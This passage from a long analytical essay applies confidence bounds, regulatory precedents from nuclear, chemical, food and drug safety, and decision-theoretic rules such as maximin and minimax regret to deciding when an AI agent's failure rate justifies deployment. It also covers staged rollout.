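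This is the zero-failure formula with a limit of 1 in 20. It requires 59 runs for the reactor, compared with about 30,000 for the AI agent, only because the reactor's limit is 500 times looser. The 5% limit applies only if the pipe breaks, which is very unlikely. It would be reckless for an everyday event. An AI developer who ran 59 tasks without a failure would show only that the agent fails in fewer than one task in 20. The method also assumes that the simulation is accurate, which more runs can't establish.

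The highest of 59 runs is a rather loose bound, falling on average at about the 98th percentile of possible outcomes and sometimes much higher. Engineers can get a steadier bound from the second-highest of 93 runs or the third-highest of 124, but they have to choose the number of runs in advance. A reactor with exactly 5% of outcomes above the limit has a 4.85% chance of passing with one set of 59 runs, but a 22% chance if its owner tries five sets and reports the best.

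The commission instead compares means with its limits when an owner wants to change the terms of a plant's licence, for example to test a pump less often. The owner estimates how much the change would add to the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core. Under the commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174, an increase of less than 1 in a million per year counts as very small. The commission will consider an increase of up to 1 in 100,000 per year if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 per year. When a mean is close to a limit, the commission expects a more thorough analysis of the uncertainty. It also requires the plant to keep adequate safety margins and several independent layers of protection.

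Using the mean is less lenient than it sounds, because estimates of rare accidents are usually skewed, like those of the chemical risks Finkel described. If the 95th percentile of a lognormal estimate is ten times its median, the mean is 2.7 times the median and falls at about the 76th percentile. The mean also suits the owner and the commission because they are comparing the plant before and after a change. Comparing upper ends can rank the two options wrongly when one is more uncertain than the other, as Nichols and Zeckhauser argued about chemicals.

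### Safety systems in factories

IEC 61511, an international standard for chemical plants, refineries and similar sites, covers the automatic systems that shut a process down when something goes wrong. Engineers use the failure rates of a system's parts, such as sensors and valves, to calculate the probability that the system will fail when needed. The 2016 edition requires them to use an upper confidence limit for each of those rates, at a confidence level of at least 70%.

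If a type of valve has failed 10 times in 1,000 years of combined use, its observed failure rate is one per 100 years. The 70% upper bound is one per 80 years, and the 95% upper bound is one per 59 years. With no failures in the same period, the 70% bound would be one per 830 years and the 95% bound would be one per 330 years. The confidence level therefore matters most for parts with few or no recorded failures.

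Engineers can accept a 70% confidence bound for the valve, even though such a bound can be wrong up to 30% of the time, because the valve is one part among several. If they used 95% bounds for every part, the combined estimate would be too cautious. The agent's developer has less reason to use 70%, because the bound on the agent's failure rate is the final figure and applies to the whole system. At 70%, the developer would need only 12,000 clean tasks to show compliance, and an agent exactly at the limit would pass 30% of the time instead of 5%.

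### Chemicals and food

#### An upper bound that may be far above the truth

For chemicals that may cause cancer, the EPA compares the upper end of the estimated risk with its limits. Animal tests use high doses, so the agency has to extrapolate to the much lower doses people receive. Its 1986 guidelines warned that even with such an upper bound, the true risk was unknown and might be as low as zero.

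The EPA's rules for cleaning up polluted land explicitly use the upper bound. For a substance known or suspected to cause cancer, an acceptable level is generally one where the upper bound on a person's extra lifetime risk of cancer is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. If a site's upper bound is 1 in 1,000, the EPA can require a clean-up without showing that anyone would get cancer. A polluter who thinks the bound is too high has to provide evidence that lowers it, such as data showing that the chemical is harmless at low doses.

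This is a reasonable way to place the burden of proof, as long as nobody uses the upper bound to predict the number of cancers.

#### Residues too small to detect

The European Food Safety Authority uses laboratory measurements of food samples to estimate how much of a contaminant people eat. Instruments can't detect amounts below a certain level, called the detection limit, so the authority calculates the estimate twice. It counts each undetected amount as zero for the lower bound and as equal to the detection limit for the upper bound.

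Suppose 2 of 100 samples of fish contain 5 units of a contaminant, and the other 98 contain less than the detection limit of 1 unit. The lower bound on the average is 0.1 and the upper bound is 1.08, almost eleven times as high. These are worst-case bounds for these 100 samples and have no confidence level. Testing another 100 fish with the same instrument would leave the gap about as wide, but a more sensitive instrument would narrow it.

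When the upper bound is below the safe intake, the authority can conclude that there is no concern. When even the lower bound is above it, the authority can conclude that intake is too high, and more sensitive measurements wouldn't change that. In 2020, it reached the second conclusion about PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals used in non-stick and water-repellent products. It set a tolerable weekly intake of 4.4 nanograms per kilogram of body weight for four of them combined. Across European surveys, the lower bound on the average intake of adolescents and adults was 3 to 22 nanograms, and for young children it was about twice as high. The upper bounds were 4 to 49 times as high as the lower ones.

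The authority considered the lower bounds more reliable, because most of the gap came from insensitive instruments. It concluded from them and from PFAS levels in people's blood that part of the population was taking in too much. The EU then set maximum levels for these chemicals in eggs, fish and meat, which applied from 2023. Had the authority relied on the upper bounds, food producers could have objected that the estimates reflected detection limits rather than contamination in the food. The lower bounds left little room for that objection, but the result was undecided for the groups at the bottom of the range. Their average lower bound of 3 nanograms is within the tolerable intake, while the matching upper bound of at least 12 is above it.

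A lower bound can thus justify action, but it is a poor basis for declaring something safe. A laboratory with a bad enough instrument would detect nothing and report a lower bound of zero. If zero were enough to pass, producers would have an incentive to choose that laboratory.

### Proposals for AI

The rules in this section, with the figure that each compares with its limit, are as follows.

| Rule | Figure that decides | Who must produce more evidence if the result is undecided |
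|---|---|---|
| FDA, diabetes drugs, 2008 to 2020 | Upper end, two-sided 95% | The company |
| US nuclear regulator, cooling accidents | Upper end, 95/95 | The plant's owner |
| US nuclear regulator, licence changes | Mean | The plant's owner, mainly when the mean is close to the limit |
| IEC 61511, shutdown systems | Upper end, at least 70% | The plant's engineers |
| EPA, polluted land | Upper bound on cancer risk | The polluter |
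| European Food Safety Authority, PFAS | Lower bound, to show excessive intake | The regulator |

Proposals for AI have mostly left open which end of a bound to compare with the limit. For example, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) discusses tests of *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a dangerous task when a model helps them. It suggests that a developer check whether the mean uplift or the upper end of its confidence interval, depending on the statistical approach, is below the threshold.

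Suppose the threshold is an uplift of 20 percentage points, and a study finds 12 points with a 95% interval of 2 to 22. The model passes if regulators compare the mean with the threshold, but fails if they compare the upper end. Raman and colleagues add in a footnote that an interval that overlaps the threshold, as this one does, should lead to more work with a larger sample. A developer could then rely on the mean only when the upper end was also below the threshold, which makes the mean hard to use as a separate rule. If the estimate stayed at 12, lowering the upper end to 20 would take about 1.6 times as many participants.

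They also recommend setting thresholds conservatively, such as halfway to a human expert's ability for models whose weights anyone can download. A regulator who sets a threshold this way and also requires the upper end of the bound to stay within it counts some of the same uncertainty twice. That may be justified, but the regulator should be aware of it.

They also suggest acting on the width itself. For uses such as healthcare or lending, regulators could forbid deployment when the risk estimate is highly uncertain, even if it hasn't reached a critical level. Under this rule, the agent would be unacceptable after 3,000 clean tasks because nobody knows its failure rate well enough, and the developer would again have to produce the missing evidence.

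#### Choosing the rule that suits the provider

The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that neither the Act nor the European Commission's guidelines give a method for calculating risk. A cautious assessor can use the upper confidence bound on the probability of harm, while one who wants to avoid unnecessary regulation can use the lower bound.

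The Act often leaves this assessment to the companies that sell or use the system. For example, a company can exempt a system in one of the Act's high-risk areas if it judges that the system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues worry that companies will pick whichever interpretation gives the lowest figure, a practice they call "risk hacking". A company that assigns zero probability to harms it hasn't seen also has a reason to collect as little data as possible.

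Comparing the upper end of the bound with the limit reverses that incentive. After ten clean tasks, the agent's point estimate is zero, the same as after 30,000, but its 95% upper bound is 26%. The developer can lower that bound only by testing more. Gasiola and colleagues expect the cost to fall hardest on small and medium-sized companies. A small company might be unable to afford enough testing to show that its safe system meets the limit.

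They advise requiring estimates under several interpretations. This would make it harder to hide a convenient choice, but it doesn't cover what to do when the interpretations disagree. After 15,000 clean tasks, the agent's developer could honestly report all four figures from the start of this section, and the regulator would still need a rule to decide.

The Act needs no such rule for uses where severity alone decides, because the width of a bound on the probability is then irrelevant. For example, it bans live facial recognition by police in public places, with certain exceptions, because this seriously interferes with people's rights. Gasiola and colleagues take the ban as a sign that, under the Act, severity comes first and probability second.

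#### What a missing range hides

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of statistical reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the example, an organisation's risk threshold is 0.25. Testing and field data put the system's risk score at 0.18, and the organisation considers the system acceptable because the score is below the threshold.

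The example gives no range, so a reader can't tell whether the system meets the threshold with any confidence. Suppose the score is simply the share of test cases with a harmful result:

| Harmful results | Score | 95% upper bound | Against the threshold of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 50 | 0.18 | 0.29 | Undecided |
| 90 of 500 | 0.18 | 0.21 | Compliant |

An organisation that compares only the score with the threshold would accept both systems. It is using a point-estimate rule, perhaps without noticing, and the developer gains nothing from the other 450 cases under that rule. If the score combines several measures, as risk scores often do, the range is harder to calculate and probably wider.

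Elsewhere, Lee and colleagues do ask for confidence intervals. One of their safety case patterns requires evidence that the rate of harm is within the threshold "within statistical confidence interval", but it doesn't specify which end of the interval must be within the threshold. They also describe a trial in which an AI model replaced one of two people who score bids for government contracts. Across 200 invented bids, the inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% without it, and the permitted maximum was 5%. They report that the result was still within the tolerance when analysed with confidence intervals. But if these percentages were plain shares of the 200 bids, each would have a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 6%, so the upper end would exceed the limit, and the difference of 0.2 points could easily be chance.

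A rule for the agent could avoid these ambiguities by specifying both the test and the pass mark. For example, it could allow the developer to release the agent if the agent has at most two serious failures in a single test of 63,000 tasks. Passing would put the one-sided 95% upper bound at or below 1 in 10,000. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would pass this test 97% of the time, but would pass a test of 30,000 tasks that allows no failures only 74% of the time. An agent with a true failure rate exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000 would pass either test about 5% of the time.

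## Choosing between options when only a range is known

A regulator's limit settles some decisions, but a developer also has to decide whether an agent is worth using. If deployment could bring a gain or a loss depending on where in a range the failure rate lies, the developer needs a rule for choosing based on the range. Economists and statisticians have proposed several such rules, which can lead to different choices for the same range.

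Suppose a customer has 10,000 tasks for the agent. The work is worth 10 units in total, and each serious failure costs 2. Records of a similar agent put the failure rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, which means between 1 and 10 failures on average. The net result of deploying the agent therefore runs from +8 to −10, while holding it back gives 0. Deployment breaks even at five failures, a rate of 1 in 2,000. (The developer's usual limit of 1 in 10,000 is five times stricter. Assume that it doesn't apply to this job.)

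| Rule | Figures that decide | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Worst result: −10 if deployed, 0 if held back | Hold back |
| Minimax regret, all or nothing | Largest regret: 10 if deployed, 8 if held back | Hold back |
| Minimax regret, any fraction | Largest regret is lowest, at 4.4, for a fraction of 44% | Deploy on 44% of tasks |
| Hurwicz | Weighted average of +8 and −10 | Deploy if the worst end gets a weight below 0.44 |
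| Expected value, rate spread evenly on a logarithmic scale | +2.2 | Deploy |
| Expected value, rate spread evenly on a linear scale | −1 | Hold back |

Hardly anyone disputes that a developer should reject an option if another is at least as good in every case and better in some. That principle doesn't settle whether to deploy, because deploying is better if the rate is below 1 in 2,000 and worse if it is above. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues that in such cases an analyst can call a choice reasonable but can't call it optimal.

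### Planning for the worst case

A developer who follows *maximin* picks the option whose worst possible result is best. The rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) built on the mathematics of zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In a book a year later, Wald called this kind of solution generally reasonable when the experimenter has no prior distribution.

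The link with games suggests that maximin makes most sense when there is an adversary. If attackers can choose the agent's tasks and will look for the ones it gets wrong, the developer should plan for a failure rate near the top of the range. This reason doesn't apply to ordinary customers, who don't choose their tasks to make the agent fail.

Critics usually complain that maximin ignores benefits that don't occur in the worst case. Suppose an agent at the good end of the range would also win the developer a contract worth 1,000 units. The range would become +1,008 to −10, and a developer who followed maximin would still hold back. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, recounts that the statistician Leonard Savage called the rule ultrapessimistic in 1951. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes the rule as ultra-conservative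 by design, so its defenders would expect this result.

Maximin is harder to defend when it gives the same answer regardless of new evidence. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, consider a policymaker who must keep the status quo or adopt a new policy, using data that may not reveal the better choice, however much is collected. They prove that in a broad class of such problems, maximin favours the status quo whatever the data are.

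The agent's developer would have the same problem. In Wald's theory, the developer chooses a plan for using test results before running the test, and judges each plan by its average result at each possible failure rate. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, any plan that sometimes deploys the agent loses a little on average, even if it requires 30,000 clean tasks first. A plan that never deploys the agent loses nothing, so it has the best worst case.

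A developer can avoid this by running the test first and then applying maximin to the confidence bound. After about 6,000 clean tasks, the 95% upper bound falls below the break-even rate of 1 in 2,000. But the result then depends on the choice of a 95% confidence level, which maximin does not determine.

### Limiting regret

Savage proposed comparing options by *regret*, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best one available in the circumstances. If the agent would have failed only once, holding it back means a regret of 8. If it would fail ten times, deploying it means a regret of 10. The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, so the developer holds the agent back, although the two regrets are close.

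If the developer can deploy the agent on a fraction f of the tasks, the regret is 8(1 − f) at the good end of the range and 10f at the bad end. The two are equal when f is 8/18, or about 44%. The largest regret is then 4.4 instead of 8, and the net result lies between +3.6 and −4.4. Manski compares this kind of splitting to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. It guarantees some error at either end of the range but reduces the largest possible error.

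Unlike maximin, minimax regret counts missed benefits. With the extra contract worth 1,000 units, holding back would have a regret of 1,008, so the developer would deploy. The general case for the rule, made in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, is that a choice with a small maximum regret is close to the best one whatever the truth is.

#### Using regret to set a pass mark

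Manski also recommends regret as a replacement for standard hypothesis tests, which medical researchers often use to choose treatments. By convention, these tests allow a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better than the old one, and a 10 to 20% chance of rejecting one that is better. Manski points out that the theory behind the tests doesn't justify these percentages. The tests also don't account for how much patients lose from each mistake, whereas regret does, because it is the probability of a wrong choice multiplied by the resulting loss.

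The agent's developer could use this to decide how many failures to allow in a test of 3,000 tasks. The table shows the largest regret from each kind of mistake across the range of failure rates.

| Plan | Holding back a good agent | Deploying a bad agent | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never deploy | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Deploy after no failures | 2.7 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Deploy after at most one failure | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
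| Deploy after at most two failures | 0.3 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Always deploy | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The best of these plans allows one failure. Under it, an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks would pass the test 20% of the time. The usual 5% standard would rule this out, but it is acceptable here because holding back a good agent does almost as much harm as deploying a bad one. If failures did more harm, the same calculation would give a stricter pass mark.

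#### How the list of options changes the choice

One objection to minimax regret is that adding an option that won't be chosen can change the choice between the others. Suppose the customer could also give the agent 20,000 tasks, for a net result between +16 and −20. The largest regret from holding back is now 16, because the developer might miss out on the larger gain. The largest regret is 20 for deploying on 20,000 tasks and still 10 for deploying on 10,000. The developer therefore deploys on 10,000 tasks, although it would have held back if the 20,000-task option weren't available.

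Allowing fractions doesn't remove the problem. If the full job is 20,000 tasks, 44% of it is about 8,900 tasks, twice as many as before, even though nobody has learned anything new about the agent.

Manski answers that people should judge a rule by how well it serves them in the decision they face, and that consistency between different lists of options has no value of its own. This is reasonable when circumstances fix the list. But a developer usually writes its own list, and a developer that wanted to release an agent could add a reckless option to make a risky one look moderate. Outside reviewers should check which options a regret calculation includes.

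Minimax regret may also fail to give a single answer. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that when the data leave enough doubt, infinitely many plans tie for the lowest maximum regret. All of these plans randomise the choice for some data, and they can lead to quite different decisions from the same results. They recommend the plan that randomises least often, since officials may find it hard to randomise a policy.

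### Weighing the two ends

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise in 1951. The decision-maker gives weight w to an option's worst result and 1 − w to its best, and chooses the option with the highest weighted average. Deploying the agent scores 8(1 − w) − 10w, which is above zero when w is less than about 0.44. Maximin is the special case in which w is 1.

The weight describes how cautious the decision-maker is and doesn't come from the evidence, so no test of the agent could show which weight is right. A developer with a weight of 0.3 and a regulator with a weight of 0.6 would disagree about this agent, but they would at least know that they disagreed about how cautious to be.

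Hurwicz's rule also ignores every outcome between the best and the worst. Suppose the developer considers three scenarios and can't say how likely each is. One agent would give +8, +7 and −10 in the three scenarios, and another would give +8, −9 and −10. The first agent is never worse and is far better in the second scenario, yet the two get the same score for every weight.

The flaw extends beyond Hurwicz's formula. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains a proof that anyone who has no probabilities and accepts four plausible conditions must consider only the best and worst results. One of the conditions is that splitting a scenario in two, or merging two scenarios with the same results, shouldn't affect the choice. Nine scenarios with a gain and one with a loss then count the same as one with a gain and nine with a loss. A commenter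 on the post concludes from this that someone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weight the cases in the middle.

### Averaging over the range

A developer who is willing to assign probabilities to the failure rates in the range can calculate the expected value of deployment, but the range doesn't determine those probabilities. If the failure rate is spread evenly on a linear scale, the agent will fail 5.5 times on average, and the expected result is −1. If it is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a rate between 1 and 2 in 10,000 is as likely as one between 5 and 10 in 10,000, the average is 3.9 failures and the expected result is +2.2. The chance that deployment would lose money is 56% with the linear spread and 30% with the logarithmic one.

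The logarithmic spread is probably closer to how engineers think about a rate when they are unsure of its order of magnitude. But that is a weak reason to rely on it for a decision, because the choice of scale changes the answer from "hold back" to "deploy".

Manski calls exact predictions *incredible certitude* when they rest on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. One variety is "dueling certitudes", in which analysts make contradictory predictions from different assumptions. For example, two teams might report +2.2 and −1 from the same records without mentioning the scale. Manski blames incentives, since scientists gain from strong findings and the public wants simple answers.

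#### Reporting the range that the evidence supports

Manski's alternative is to report every value consistent with the data and with assumptions most people would accept. Econometricians call this *partial identification*. It deals with uncertainty that would remain even with unlimited data. For example, suppose the similar agent has done many millions of tasks and fails once in 3,200. If engineers are confident only that the new agent's rate is within a factor of 3.2 of that, the range is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and more records of the similar agent won't narrow it.

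Missing results have a similar effect. Suppose the checking program can't score 30 of the agent's 3,000 test tasks and finds no failures in the rest. The share of test tasks that failed could be anything from zero to 1%. As with food residues too small to detect, more tests of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range. The unscored tasks may have failed more often than the scored ones, because a failure that crashes the agent might also stop the program from scoring the task. Analysts often assume the two groups are alike, which would put the failure rate here at zero and could hide such failures.

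Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges that people have less reason to believe, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. In one of his examples, records from three doctors put their patients' survival rates at 40 to 70%, 20 to 60% and 50 to 100%. If all three groups of patients have the same survival rate, that rate is between 50 and 60%. If they don't, this narrower range may be wrong for every group. A developer who combined records from three similar agents in this way would take the same risk.

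Expected value is still useful here. The developer can start from the break-even point and consider whether it is reasonable to expect fewer than five failures, without having to defend an exact distribution. New evidence can also make the choice of distribution less important. Suppose the new agent completes its own test of 3,000 tasks without a failure. Updating on this result raises the expected value from +2.2 to +4.8 with the logarithmic spread and from −1 to +2.6 with the linear one. Deployment now has a positive expected value under both, so the two teams no longer need to agree on a scale.

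### Using several distributions at once

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed a rule that lies between maximin and expected value. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected value under every distribution in a set, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

Gilboa and Schmeidler start from an experiment suggested by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People can win $100 by guessing the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. They typically don't care which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability fits these preferences, because anyone who thinks red is less than 50% likely in the second urn should prefer betting on black there to betting on the first urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler's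 rule fits them because, if red could have any probability from 0 to 100%, a bet on either colour in the second urn has a lowest expected value of zero, compared with $50 for the first urn.

Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions acts as if following this rule. One condition is that someone who is indifferent between two options never thinks a mixture of them is worse than either. The mixture can be better because it hedges. For example, someone who splits the stake between red and black in the second urn is sure to win $50.

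A developer who considers both the linear and the logarithmic spread would not deploy the agent at first, because the lower expected value is −1. After the clean run, the lower value rises to +2.6, and the developer would deploy. This version of caution responds to evidence, unlike Wald's, but the outcome depends on which distributions are in the set. If one of them assigns probability 1 to a rate of 1 in 1,000, no test result can change that distribution, and the developer never deploys.

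In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) match each rule to what the decision-maker knows. Expected value suits someone with a single probability distribution, maximin and minimax regret suit someone with no probabilities, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule suits someone with a set of distributions. Most developers are probably in the last position, because they have records of similar systems but can't justify choosing one distribution.

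### Elga's objection

The philosopher Adam Elga argues that a perfectly rational person never has a mere range of probabilities. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, asks the reader to imagine two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one offered straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

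Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both. Anyone with an exact probability will accept at least one, because Bet A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60% and Bet B if it is above 40%. But if someone's probability is the whole range from 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so refusing either one seems reasonable. That person could refuse both and give up a certain $5.

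A developer could make this mistake if its departments decided separately. Deploying the agent earns 8 units if the agent rarely fails and loses 10 if it often does. Suppose the developer can also sell a repair service that loses 6 units in the first case and earns 12 in the second. Doing both earns 2 units at either end of the range. If one department rejects the agent and another rejects the service, each because of its option's worst case, the developer misses a sure gain.

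Elga considers several ways to keep the range while ruling out the double refusal, and rejects them all. One is to bet according to the middle of the range, 45%. Elga replies that if the evidence can't fix an exact probability, it would be strange for it to fix exact betting odds. (For the agent, the middle also depends on the scale. It gives −1 on a linear scale and +3.7 on a logarithmic one.)

Another proposal is that refusing Bet A narrows the person's range to between 60% and 80%, so they then accept Bet B. But they would be changing their opinion about the weather because of their own choice, which is not evidence about the weather. A third proposal is that a person may refuse Bet B unless they have already refused Bet A. Elga objects that Bet B has the same possible payoffs whether or not Bet A came first, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

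The philosopher Isaac Levi, who defended ranges, had already accepted that refusing both bets can be rational. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much and that people with imprecise probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga hasn't proved his case.

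In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that the original argument doesn't work against Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. A person who follows that rule and thinks ahead will see that they would want Bet B after accepting Bet A, since the pair guarantees $5, but would refuse Bet B after refusing Bet A. They therefore accept both. But Elga notes that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, which would be a problem in a rule for deciding whether to run more safety tests.

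Even if Elga is right that a rational person must use one exact probability, different rational people can choose different ones, so the argument can't help the agent's developer settle whether the expected result is +2.2 or −1. The practical lesson is to assess linked decisions together, whichever rule the developer uses.

### When the width itself should matter

Maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule all depend on the ends of the range. For someone who maximises expected value and is neutral about risk, the width of the range often makes no difference. For example, suppose one agent is known to fail at a rate of 4 in 10,000, while another's rate is either 1 or 7 in 10,000, with equal probability. Both are expected to fail four times in 10,000 tasks, so deploying either has an expected result of +2. The table shows two changes that would make one agent preferable to the other.

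| | Rate certainly 4 in 10,000 | Rate 1 or 7 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each failure costs 2 | +2 | +2 |
| Total cost is half the square of the number of failures | +2 | −2.5 |
| Each failure costs 2, and the developer can learn the rate first | +2 | +4 |

#### Harm that grows faster than failures

In the second row, one failure costs 0.5 units, four cost 8 and seven cost 24.5. The bad case adds more harm than the good case saves, so the uncertain agent is worse by 4.5 units. That is half the variance of the expected number of failures, which is 9. (For simplicity, the figures ignore chance variation in the number of failures at a given rate, which adds the same average cost to both agents.)

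Costs could grow like this if the developer has enough staff to restore one customer's records but not seven customers' at once, or if repeated failures lead a regulator to shut the service down. Who suffers the failures may also matter. Beckers and colleagues warn that adding up expected harm can mislead, because people feel differently about a policy that harms 1,000 random members of a population and one that harms 1,000 people from the same disadvantaged group. If a high failure rate would concentrate most of the failures in one group of customers, counting failures would understate the harm.

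Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of failures, and then uncertainty counts in the agent's favour. Suppose the first serious failure ruins the developer's reputation and later ones do no further harm. Over 10,000 tasks, the agent with the known failure rate has a 98% chance of failing at least once, while the agent with the uncertain rate has only an 82% chance, because it may be the kind that rarely fails. So a wide range isn't automatically a reason for caution, even when the possible harm is severe.

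#### Evidence that arrives before the commitment

In the last row, the developer learns the uncertain agent's rate before deciding whether to deploy it. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, deployment is worth +8. If it is 7 in 10,000, deployment would be worth −4, so the developer doesn't deploy and gets 0. The average is +4, which makes the information worth 2 units. Learning more about the other agent is worth nothing, because its rate is already certain.

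A real test is less informative. If the developer runs 3,000 tasks and deploys the uncertain agent after at most one failure, the expected result is about +3.1, so the test is worth up to 1.1 units. A test of 10,000 tasks, with up to three failures allowed, would be worth about 1.8. A test of only 59 tasks would be worth about 0.06, because it would almost always show no failures, whatever the true failure rate. The developer can compare these figures with the cost of testing and the losses from delay.

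Maximin can hide the value of learning the failure rate. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) defines the value of learning as the improvement in the best worst-case result, and notes that one can only bound it before collecting data. For the original range of 1 to 10 failures, learning the rate would be worth 8 units if the agent was at the good end and nothing if it was at the bad end, so a developer who always plans for the worst would see no reason to run a test.

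False certainty also hides the value of further research. Manski (2026) listed this among the harms of "incredible certitude" in an award speech. A developer who reports an expected result of +2.2 as if it were a fact has no reason to test further, although another 3,000 tasks might show that the agent should never be used.

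## Limiting deployment while a bound is wide

A developer who has 3,000 clean tasks but needs 30,000 can choose or combine several options between releasing the agent to everyone and shelving it.

| Option | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test further | Narrows the bound | Delays the benefits |
| Cap exposure | Limits how many failures can happen | Doesn't limit how bad one failure is |
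| Restrict uses | Removes tasks that the test left out, or where failure does most harm | Someone has to enforce the restriction |
| Add safeguards | Stops some failures from doing harm | May miss the failures that matter |
| Monitor, with a stopping rule | Ends the deployment when failures appear | Works only for failures that people notice in time |

A safeguard can take the least work of these options. Suppose the developer adds a program that holds back destructive commands until a person confirms them. The rate of harmful failures is then the agent's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the program lets through. At 97.5% confidence, the 3,000 clean tasks put the agent's rate below about 1 in 810, so the program must let through no more than 8% of failures. Catching all of 44 planted failures would show this at the same confidence level. Both bounds hold together with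 at least 95% confidence. The 44 planted failures would therefore replace 27,000 more test tasks, if they resemble real failures.

### When more testing is worth the delay

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that releasing self-driving cars quickly could prevent some of the deaths that human drivers cause, but releasing them prematurely could cause more. It proposes starting with an expectation that the car meets its safety target, backed by whatever evidence is practicable, and then using data from the road to firm up that expectation. It describes a robust safety culture as essential to this approach.

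A rough calculation can show how long a delay is worth accepting. The agent from the previous section has an uncertain failure rate, either 1 or 7 in 10,000 tasks, and each failure loses 2 units. If customers set it 10,000 tasks a month, deploying it immediately earns 2 units a month on average, while deciding after a test of 3,000 tasks earns about 3.1.

If the test takes up a share s of the time for which the agent would be in use, the average falls to 3.1 × (1 − s). Testing first is worthwhile until s reaches 1 − 2/3.1, or about 35%. For a model that the developer will replace after three months, that is about one month. (The cost of running the test shortens this.)

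The developer could also treat the first 3,000 customer tasks as the test. Over one month, this would earn 0.6 units during those tasks and about 2.2 afterwards, or 2.8 in total. A separate test would earn more only if it took less than about three days. But this comparison assumes that the developer notices every failure immediately and that 2 units cover the harm.

### Capping exposure

Minimax regret also favoured deploying the agent on only some tasks, to hedge against either mistake. In a staged deployment, the developer also learns from each stage before allowing the next. The FDA's rule for diabetes drugs similarly let a drug go on sale once it met a looser limit, while its maker collected the evidence for a stricter one.

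Suppose the developer tolerates at most one expected serious failure per stage. If the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the agent can do 1,000 customer tasks in the next stage. If it completes those without a serious failure, it has 4,000 clean tasks in all, and the following stage can have about 1,335. Each clean stage increases the total number of clean tasks by about a third.

| Stage | Clean tasks beforehand | 95% upper bound | Tasks allowed |
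|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 1,335 | 1,335 |
| 4 | 7,100 | 1 in 2,375 | 2,375 |
| 6 | 12,700 | 1 in 4,200 | 4,200 |
| 8 | 22,500 | 1 in 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Full release | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | No cap |

An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks would cause an average of 27 serious failures in the 27,000 customer tasks. If the developer ends the rollout after any stage with a failure, the average drops to 1.7, because the agent has only a 10% chance of reaching the third stage.

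The early stages of deployment mainly protect against a safety assessment that was badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*. Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of new airliner models crash at most once in 10 million flights, while the other 10% crash once in 100. A passenger on a new model would then face a risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the assessment was wrong. After 1,000 flights without an accident, the risk would fall to about 1.5 in 10 million. But if the less safe models crashed once in 10,000 flights, 1,000 flights without an accident would hardly help to identify them.

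#### Tasks and calendar time

A cap on tasks isn't enough. At 200,000 tasks a day, all eight stages would finish in just over three hours, but a customer might not notice a missing record for days. Each stage also has to last long enough for people to notice its failures. If that takes two weeks per stage, the rollout takes about four months.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, plan the growth of a fleet of self-driving cars around a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation before the chance of a mishap exceeds an accepted level. For the agent, with a flat prior and an accepted chance of 10%, the horizon is about 330 tasks after 3,000 clean ones and 3,300 after 30,000. Clean operation therefore extends the horizon, but growing deployment uses it up faster. If the horizon doubles and customers set twice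 as many tasks a day, it still lasts the same number of days.

#### What one failure means

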